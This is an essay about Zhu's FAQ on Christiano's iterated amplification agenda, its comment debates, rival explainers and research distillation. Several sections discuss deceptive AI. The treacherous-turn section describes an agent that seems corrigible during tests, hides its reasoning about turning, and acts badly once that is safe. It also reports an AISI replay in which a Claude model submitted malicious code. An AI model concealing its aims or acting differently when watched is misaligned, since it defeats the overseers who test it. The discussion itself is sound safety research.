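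Christiano agreed that such inspection would solve the alignment problem, but not that it would let people build a useful AI directly. An inspector might recognize which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which are effective, and an AI built from the safe ones could be hopelessly slow. This answers the claim that the two abilities are equivalent, but the agenda also requires a safe AI to be fast enough to compete.

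He also thought this part of the argument rested on a misreading of his proposal. He hoped that if an AI has learned how to cause a catastrophe, developers can arrange the oversight so that explaining how an action would cause it is not much harder. He conceded that this involved several hard steps, especially looking inside the AI's complicated model of the world to justify the claim that an action is catastrophic.

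### A gap in the inductive argument

The safety argument for iterated amplification resembles a proof by induction: if one generation of assistants is safe, it should train the next to be safe too. Christiano wanted two guarantees for each generation, that it performs well on average and that it never behaves incorrigibly on any input. One commenter noticed that even if the amplified team meets both guarantees, the new agent it trains may not. The team has to find any hidden flaw in the new agent, and a team that performs well on average might miss an obscure one, even if the team itself is perfectly corrigible.

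Christiano answered that the team's task is to find an input on which B will behave badly, and that a team that performs well on average will probably find one if it exists. The commenter replied that the team might catch the flaws in every agent it could have to check except B, the one it actually trains. Its average performance over possible agents would then be excellent, but it would still miss the flaws in B.

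Christiano then explained that he wasn't averaging over possible agents. The team would get the task of checking the current agent over and over, as about half of all its work, so a team that failed at this would be performing badly on average. If it fails 10% of the time, 10% of the checks fail, which is different from B being dangerous 10% of the time. If each check independently has a 90% chance of finding a flaw, three checks all miss it with probability

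0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

He hoped this would turn average performance into a worst-case guarantee. One objection was that a single bad agent could do the damage even if most agents were safe. He replied that developers could freeze an agent that seems fine and test it for much longer.

Repetition helps less if every check has the same blind spot. Christiano's argument doesn't require independent checks, because the assistants keep learning from the checking work. It relies on a kind of learning theory result in which a learner, over a long series of tasks, does almost as well on average as the best model in some comparison set. In one version, the total shortfall over T tasks is at most 2√(dT log d), where d is the number of options. The average shortfall is then at most 2√(d log d / T), and four times as many tasks halve this bound. The commenter objected that d might be astronomically large,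 which would make the bound useless. Christiano expected demonstrations from the amplified team to spare the learner from trying options at random. He also said that developers could see in practice whether this was working, and that he didn't expect this problem to block his approach.

The argument does require that some learnable model could do the checking well, or, as Christiano put it, that the task is "not too hard". If it is too hard, he wrote, "we are just screwed anyway". His reply shows that the guarantee can cover the agent that matters, but not that the task is easy enough. The feedback is another weakness, because the learning signal also comes from Amplify(A). If the whole team overlooks a flaw, there is no error to learn from.

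### Zhu's agent that watches for tests

Zhu also raised a worry about the plan the FAQ explained. Christiano thought that somewhat corrigible agents would tend to become more so. Zhu suspected that training would more easily produce agents that seem corrigible until they can carry out a treacherous turn, behaving well while being tested and badly once it is safe or useful to do so. Such an agent might spend 99% of its thought doing exactly what a corrigible agent would do, and 1% working out whether and how to turn. Zhu argued that there are so many ways to hide the 1% that only a complete understanding of the agent's internal workings would reveal it, and that nothing like existing transparency techniques could provide that understanding.

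Part of Zhu's reasoning was that agents trained for short-term approval might end up serving long-term ends, if they reasoned in a way that took account of similar decisions elsewhere. Christiano dismissed this step as a non sequitur, because training would select against an agent that gave up approval now for approval later. But the threat didn't depend on it, since an agent could simply have a different goal and wait. He accepted that threat, and disputed only that stopping it requires complete understanding. He had three hopes:

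- Adversarial training: a second system looks for situations that would make the agent turn, and training corrects what it finds. The adversary could share the agent's internal workings, so that whatever the agent uses to look for an opportunity also helps the adversary to construct one.
- Verification: developers test a whole range of inputs at once, instead of one at a time, and check that the agent behaves acceptably across the range. He described this only vaguely.
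- Interpretability: developers look inside the network for the computation that asks whether to turn. Gradient descent keeps only what improves behaviour in training, so this computation would have to be tied up with machinery that does useful work, which should make it easier to find.

Zhu replied that adversarial training makes it harder for the agent to tell a test from real use, but doesn't stop a very cautious 1% from trying and usually failing. Interpretability also can't remove thoughts it doesn't detect. Christiano's criterion was whether a dangerous input is much more likely to turn up in training than in use. He suggested making the adversary's job easier than the agent's, for instance by letting the adversary set the network's internal activity directly, or by counting any suspicious thought as a success for the adversary even if no harmful action follows.

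That is a better standard than complete understanding, but still demanding. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute replayed a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project, and found that newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were being tested. These models mentioned their suspicion openly, but Zhu's agent would keep quiet about it, so testers who saw only its good behaviour couldn't tell whether it was safe or had recognised the test.

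### Where the FAQ and Christiano's comments differ

In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu writes that the overseers make a new agent safe partly by "punishing it for thinking subversive thoughts". Christiano says the overseer judges what the agent does and what it would do in hypothetical situations. In his account, the overseer looks inside the agent only to help make those judgments or to find situations worth testing. It may do this without reading the agent's thoughts, by using the agent's internal activity the way the agent does.

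The difference is mainly in emphasis. Christiano wanted training to push against any treacherous thinking that developers could detect, and the FAQ mentions teams that create tempting situations for the agent. But Zhu gives those teams half a sentence and returns several times to the auditor and the agent's justifications. A reader would naturally conclude that the scheme depends on the agent explaining itself honestly. Zhu attacks almost exactly that scheme in the comments, telling Christiano that things can't work out if the overseer inspects only the agent's justifications and "something like its verbal loop". The FAQ may not have caused Yudkowsky's similar objection, which came from an older argument with Christiano, but he would have found little in it to correct his view.

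Zhu and Christiano also have a smaller disagreement about theory. Zhu says that formalising corrigibility might require substantial progress on the mathematical research that Yudkowsky's institute favoured. In the comments, Christiano says that building a corrigible AI doesn't require defining agency, just as a sailmaker needs to know some facts about the wind but not a complete definition of it. Both can be right, because proving that a system will stay corrigible takes more than building one that does.

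The FAQ is more misleading about corrigibility itself. Zhu calls corrigibility robust because corrigible agents tend to become more corrigible, and presents this tendency as the main reason to expect corrigibility to survive many rounds of training. In the comments, Christiano says that the agenda doesn't rely on corrigibility carrying over to new situations. Both claims can be true only if "robust" means something narrower than it appears to. For example, an agent might recover from small errors while its overseers keep training and testing it, but still fail in a situation they never tested.

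Christiano relies on the tendency only to ensure that a slight loss of quality in one round won't gradually turn a corrigible agent into a treacherous one. Any treacherous turn would then have to be a distinct event, which adversarial training, verification and interpretability are meant to prevent. The FAQ includes most of these pieces and lists worst-case guarantees first among the open problems, but Zhu doesn't explain that the tendency and these techniques address different problems. A reader who knew only the FAQ would probably defend the agenda by arguing that cautious agents grow more cautious, but Christiano's case depended more on whether testers could find the one input that makes an agent turn treacherous.

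## How readers used the FAQ, and how it compares with other explanations

LessWrong's moderators curated the FAQ and Zhu's post on agent foundations, which means they added both to the site's recommended posts. They were behind on other work and gave no reasons for the choice. The site's vote on the best posts of 2018 is a clearer sign of the FAQ's standing. According to *2018 Review*, which reported the results in January 2020, the FAQ came seventh of the 20 posts about AI.

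The ranking is rough. Only 59 of 430 eligible users voted, and the median post got 17 votes. Each voter had 500 points, and the number of points a vote used rose with the square of its strength, so a vote of strength 10 used 100. The organisers estimated that moderately strong votes from two or three people could move a post about ten places in the full list of 75. If the AI posts were spread evenly through that list, that would be two or three places among them, so the FAQ could easily have come fourth or tenth. The voters were also helping to choose posts for a book of the site's best writing, and nobody tested whether the FAQ helped them understand Christiano.

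The best testimony comes from a reader who commented that *Paul's research agenda FAQ* was the first thing that helped them understand the whole agenda rather than bits of it, and that it was "a major contributing factor" in why they came to work on it. This is one person's memory, but it is better evidence than ordinary praise because people who work on an agenda tend to find out whether they understood it.

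Ben Pace was enthusiastic too, but mostly about the comments. In *10 posts I like in the 2018 review* he listed the FAQ together with Yudkowsky's earlier critique, and wrote that reading them was maybe the first time he really understood Christiano's ideas. He mainly meant the dialogue between Yudkowsky and Christiano, and he thanked Zhu for the explanations that let it continue. One commenter had suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano spend a weekend together instead, because Christiano was mostly rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations one at a time, which is slow. Another replied that a private conversation might be more efficient, but nobody else would be able to follow it.

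More than a dozen later posts, including a directory of open research questions and a review of alignment research, link to the FAQ. The links show that people thought the FAQ was worth pointing to, but not what anyone learned from it.

### Where readers were still lost

One commenter had thought that the helpers are copies of the human in HCH, but agents trained in the previous round in the amplification step. After reading Zhu's instruction not to picture humans in the boxes, the commenter had to make a new guess about how HCH and amplification differ.

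The first guess was close to right for the simplest version of the scheme. If distillation lost nothing, Aₙ₊₁ would behave like Hugh with copies of Aₙ, each of which would behave like Hugh with copies of Aₙ₋₁, and so on. After n rounds, the agent would act like a tree of Hughs n levels deep, with copies of A₀ at the bottom. HCH is the same tree with infinitely many levels. Zhu's correction was about who occupies each node of the tree. Christiano later made the same point in another discussion, writing that the human isn't essential and that developers might well start from a simple "core" of corrigible reasoning. But Zhu made the correction without first explaining how the tree relates to the rounds of training, so this reader lost a picture they still needed.

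Another reader thought Zhu had understated the agenda's aim. Zhu writes that the assistants would "substantially assist" people, but this reader understood Christiano to want aligned systems at least 90% as efficient as unaligned ones at achieving any objective. Zhu says at the start that the assistants should be competitive with unaligned ones, but then immediately lists things they won't do by themselves, such as preventing nuclear war, which makes the aim look more modest.

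Another reader misunderstood the first round more seriously, arguing that the first assistants would already need technology close to uploading, which means running a copy of a human mind on a computer. With that technology, the reader argued, a trusted team of fast uploads could stop dangerous AIs and work out what to do next, so the later rounds would hardly matter. The reader quoted Ajeya Cotra's summary, the introduction Zhu recommends, in which the distillation step trains a much faster agent that behaves as the original would have behaved. If the original is a human, that does sound like an upload. Zhu's answer is in the half of the FAQ about usefulness, which describes the first assistant as a restricted question-answering system, far short of a person.

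Another commenter objected to Zhu's comparison with a boss who questions an employee about a report, asking how an overseer who can't understand what the agent did without an explanation can judge whether the explanation is correct. The commenter suggested that the answer might depend on checking being easier than finding. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, even if finding them took a long search. An agent's account of why it acted has no equally simple test, and Zhu's example of the boss doesn't provide one.

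Five months after publication, a reader who was preparing to discuss the FAQ with a friend couldn't tell whether a trained agent is supposed to consult its overseer while in use and, if so, whether this would be the main safety mechanism or a backup. Another complaint was that Zhu didn't give Christiano's surname until the acknowledgements, even though Paul is a common first name. The first sentence now gives Christiano's full name, but the title still uses only "Paul".

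### Three other explanations of the agenda

Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) is a short outline of the training cycle, published as a guest post on Christiano's blog. Christiano presumably approved of it, but readers can't see what he corrected, if anything. Cotra clearly explains what the scheme needs, above all a distillation step that makes an agent faster without introducing misaligned aims. Chi Nguyen found the summary easy to understand but short on detail. One of the researchers behind recursive reward modelling, a related scheme, called it one of the two clearest accounts of what Christiano was trying to do, but still wasn't sure how it fitted into his overall agenda.

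Nguyen's own *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* is much longer and covers more of the agenda. Nguyen wrote it in about four weeks during a 2019 summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and published it a year later without updating it. Nguyen had no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety when writing it, and aimed to be "wrong rather than vague" so that mistakes would be easy to find. Christiano read the first third to half, and Nguyen included his comments word for word in the text.

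In the comments, Christiano corrected some basic points. Nguyen wrote that the agenda aims to ensure that an AI makes no catastrophic mistakes, and Christiano replied that it aims only to avoid intentional catastrophic actions. Nguyen thought the rounds of training might take anything from seconds to millennia, but Christiano wrote that they run in parallel with ordinary training and take exactly as long. Nguyen also reported Christiano's intuition, from April 2018, that a corrigible agent must be aligned. Christiano answered, "I don't really think this is true (though I may well have said it)". An explainer could therefore report Christiano's written views accurately and still be wrong about what he thought.

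Rohin Shah, who had given Zhu feedback on the FAQ, found Nguyen's account more useful with the mistakes left in, because other readers had probably made them too. The moderator who curated Nguyen's account agreed. Zhu had corrected the errors Christiano found before publishing the FAQ, so its readers got a more reliable text but couldn't learn from the mistakes. A drawback of Nguyen's method is that the second half looks just like the first, though Christiano hasn't checked it. Nguyen had to remind readers of this in the comments.

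Nguyen thought the FAQ clarified important points but didn't place them in the context of the whole agenda. That criticism is fair, though Zhu never meant the FAQ as an introduction.

In November 2020, Rafael Harth published *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, apparently without Christiano checking it. It is probably the easiest of these explanations to follow. Harth follows a person named Hannah through several rounds of training and redraws the picture after each step, so the reader can see a tree of Hannahs forming. That would have helped the commenter who was confused about HCH. Harth also explains how the trained model differs from HCH. An HCH could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but no model trained this way could, because some problems have no shortcut for a fast model to learn.

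The guide is easy to follow partly because Harth treats the distillation step as a black box and assumes it produces a fast model that is just as honest as the original and only slightly less competent. Most of Zhu's hard questions are about what has to happen inside that box. Harth also prefers to describe a system that only answers questions, and warns in a footnote that this may not represent Christiano's original agenda.

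The other half of the guide covers debate, a related proposal by Geoffrey Irving that partly answers the question about judging explanations. Two copies of an AI argue about an answer. The critic picks the step it thinks is weakest, the defender breaks that step into smaller ones, and they continue until the disagreement is small enough for Hannah to settle. This works without Hannah understanding the whole argument, as long as the critic can find the flaw.

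### Who should do the explaining

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the case for dedicated explainers in *Call For Distillers* (2022). He thought many of his colleagues wrote badly and that writing took even good writers a lot of time. He published one of his own results about two months after working out the rough mathematics because it took so long to explain, and he still wasn't satisfied with the explanation. He proposed independent explainers, who would work from published research, and adjuncts, who would work directly with a researcher or small team and regularly write up their thinking. Zhu's role fell between these two, since he chose the project independently but relied on repeated access to Christiano.

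Wentworth's examples were Rob Miles, who makes videos about alignment, and Mark Xu, who had written up some of the thinking of Christiano and another researcher, Evan Hubinger. Wentworth didn't mention Zhu. Several people praised the FAQ for helping them understand this one agenda, but nobody seems to have called it a model of research distillation.

Contests and courses followed, including a six-week programme advertised in *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*. One reader who looked back at the call said some of the results were great but many felt "kinda meh", and admitted to flinching at the word "distillation" in a title. *How to get people to produce more great exposition* had predicted that encouragement and money would mostly produce mediocre explanations, because hardly anyone knows how to produce good ones reliably. It recommended studying what makes explanations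 work. Wentworth broadly agreed, and said his call hadn't addressed the main bottleneck. He also said that readers can easily think they have understood something when they haven't, and that the remedy is to try to use what they think they've understood.

NicholasKross (2023) took the opposing view in *No, You Need to Write Clearer*, that researchers should explain their own work. Kross argued that alignment has no shared assumptions of the kind biologists have, so every author is personally responsible for making each step clear. The post still links to Zhu's FAQ, probably as the reference for Christiano's approach, even though Christiano didn't write it.

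Some of the advice fits Christiano's case well. NicholasKross tells authors to number a word's different senses, such as apple₁ and apple₂. If Christiano had written HCH₁ for the weak form and HCH₂ for the strong one, Zhu wouldn't have needed to warn readers about the difference. TurnTrout says in *Authors Have a Responsibility to Communicate Clearly* that when readers charitably reinterpret a sloppy claim, the author has less reason to be clear and readers have to find the right interpretation.

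But clear writing takes time, and a commenter pointed out that researchers can often explain an idea with much less effort to people who already share their premises. NicholasKross later conceded that clarity matters less within such groups, and that the post had ignored people with half-formed ideas to share. Much of Christiano's blog was work in progress, and he might have produced fewer ideas if he had needed to write a polished account of each one.

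Authors also can't fix a confusion they don't know about, so an explainer who was once confused, as Zhu was, has an advantage. A commenter on Wentworth's call suggested finding such confusions by sitting beside a reader who thinks aloud while reading a draft. An author can do that without an explainer, though few do.

### Non-experts and the cost of checking them

The errors in Zhu's drafts give some support to Olah and Carter's claim that researchers can't hand explanation over to less skilled non-experts. Nguyen had less training and got more basic things wrong. But both cases also suggest that a less expert writer can produce something useful if the originator checks it. Neither writer attempted the hardest part of the work Olah and Carter describe, finding a better abstraction or notation for the ideas. Zhu mostly supplied analogies, and nobody has shown that a non-expert could have done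 more.

Whether this arrangement saves effort depends on how long the checking takes. Some invented figures show how. Suppose a third party spends 100 hours on an explanation and takes up 15 hours of the researcher's time with questions and corrections, while the researcher could have written it alone in 40. Let w be the value of an hour of the researcher's time, measured in hours of the explainer's or a reader's time. The third-party explanation is cheaper when

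100 + 15w < 40w

which means w has to be more than 4. At w = 10, it costs the equivalent of 250 hours and the researcher's own version costs 400. If each reader saves two hours, the first breaks even at 125 readers and the second at 200. But if the drafts are bad enough to need 35 hours of the researcher's time, w has to be more than 20. The sum also counts the explainer's 100 hours purely as a cost, although Zhu and Nguyen both learned the agenda that way.

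By late 2026, a language model can draft a FAQ from Christiano's blog in minutes. This nearly eliminates the explainer's 100 hours, so almost all the time still required is Christiano's. A model working only from the posts might detect that he used "HCH" in two senses, but he would still have to settle which one he meant. It could also repeat his April 2018 claim about corrigibility, quoted accurately, after he had stopped believing it.

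AI can also write for authors who don't understand their own results. Reviewers could ask authors to explain their work on video to help show whether they understand it. Christiano's readers, however, didn't doubt that he understood his agenda. They needed somebody to ask him about the parts where they were stuck.
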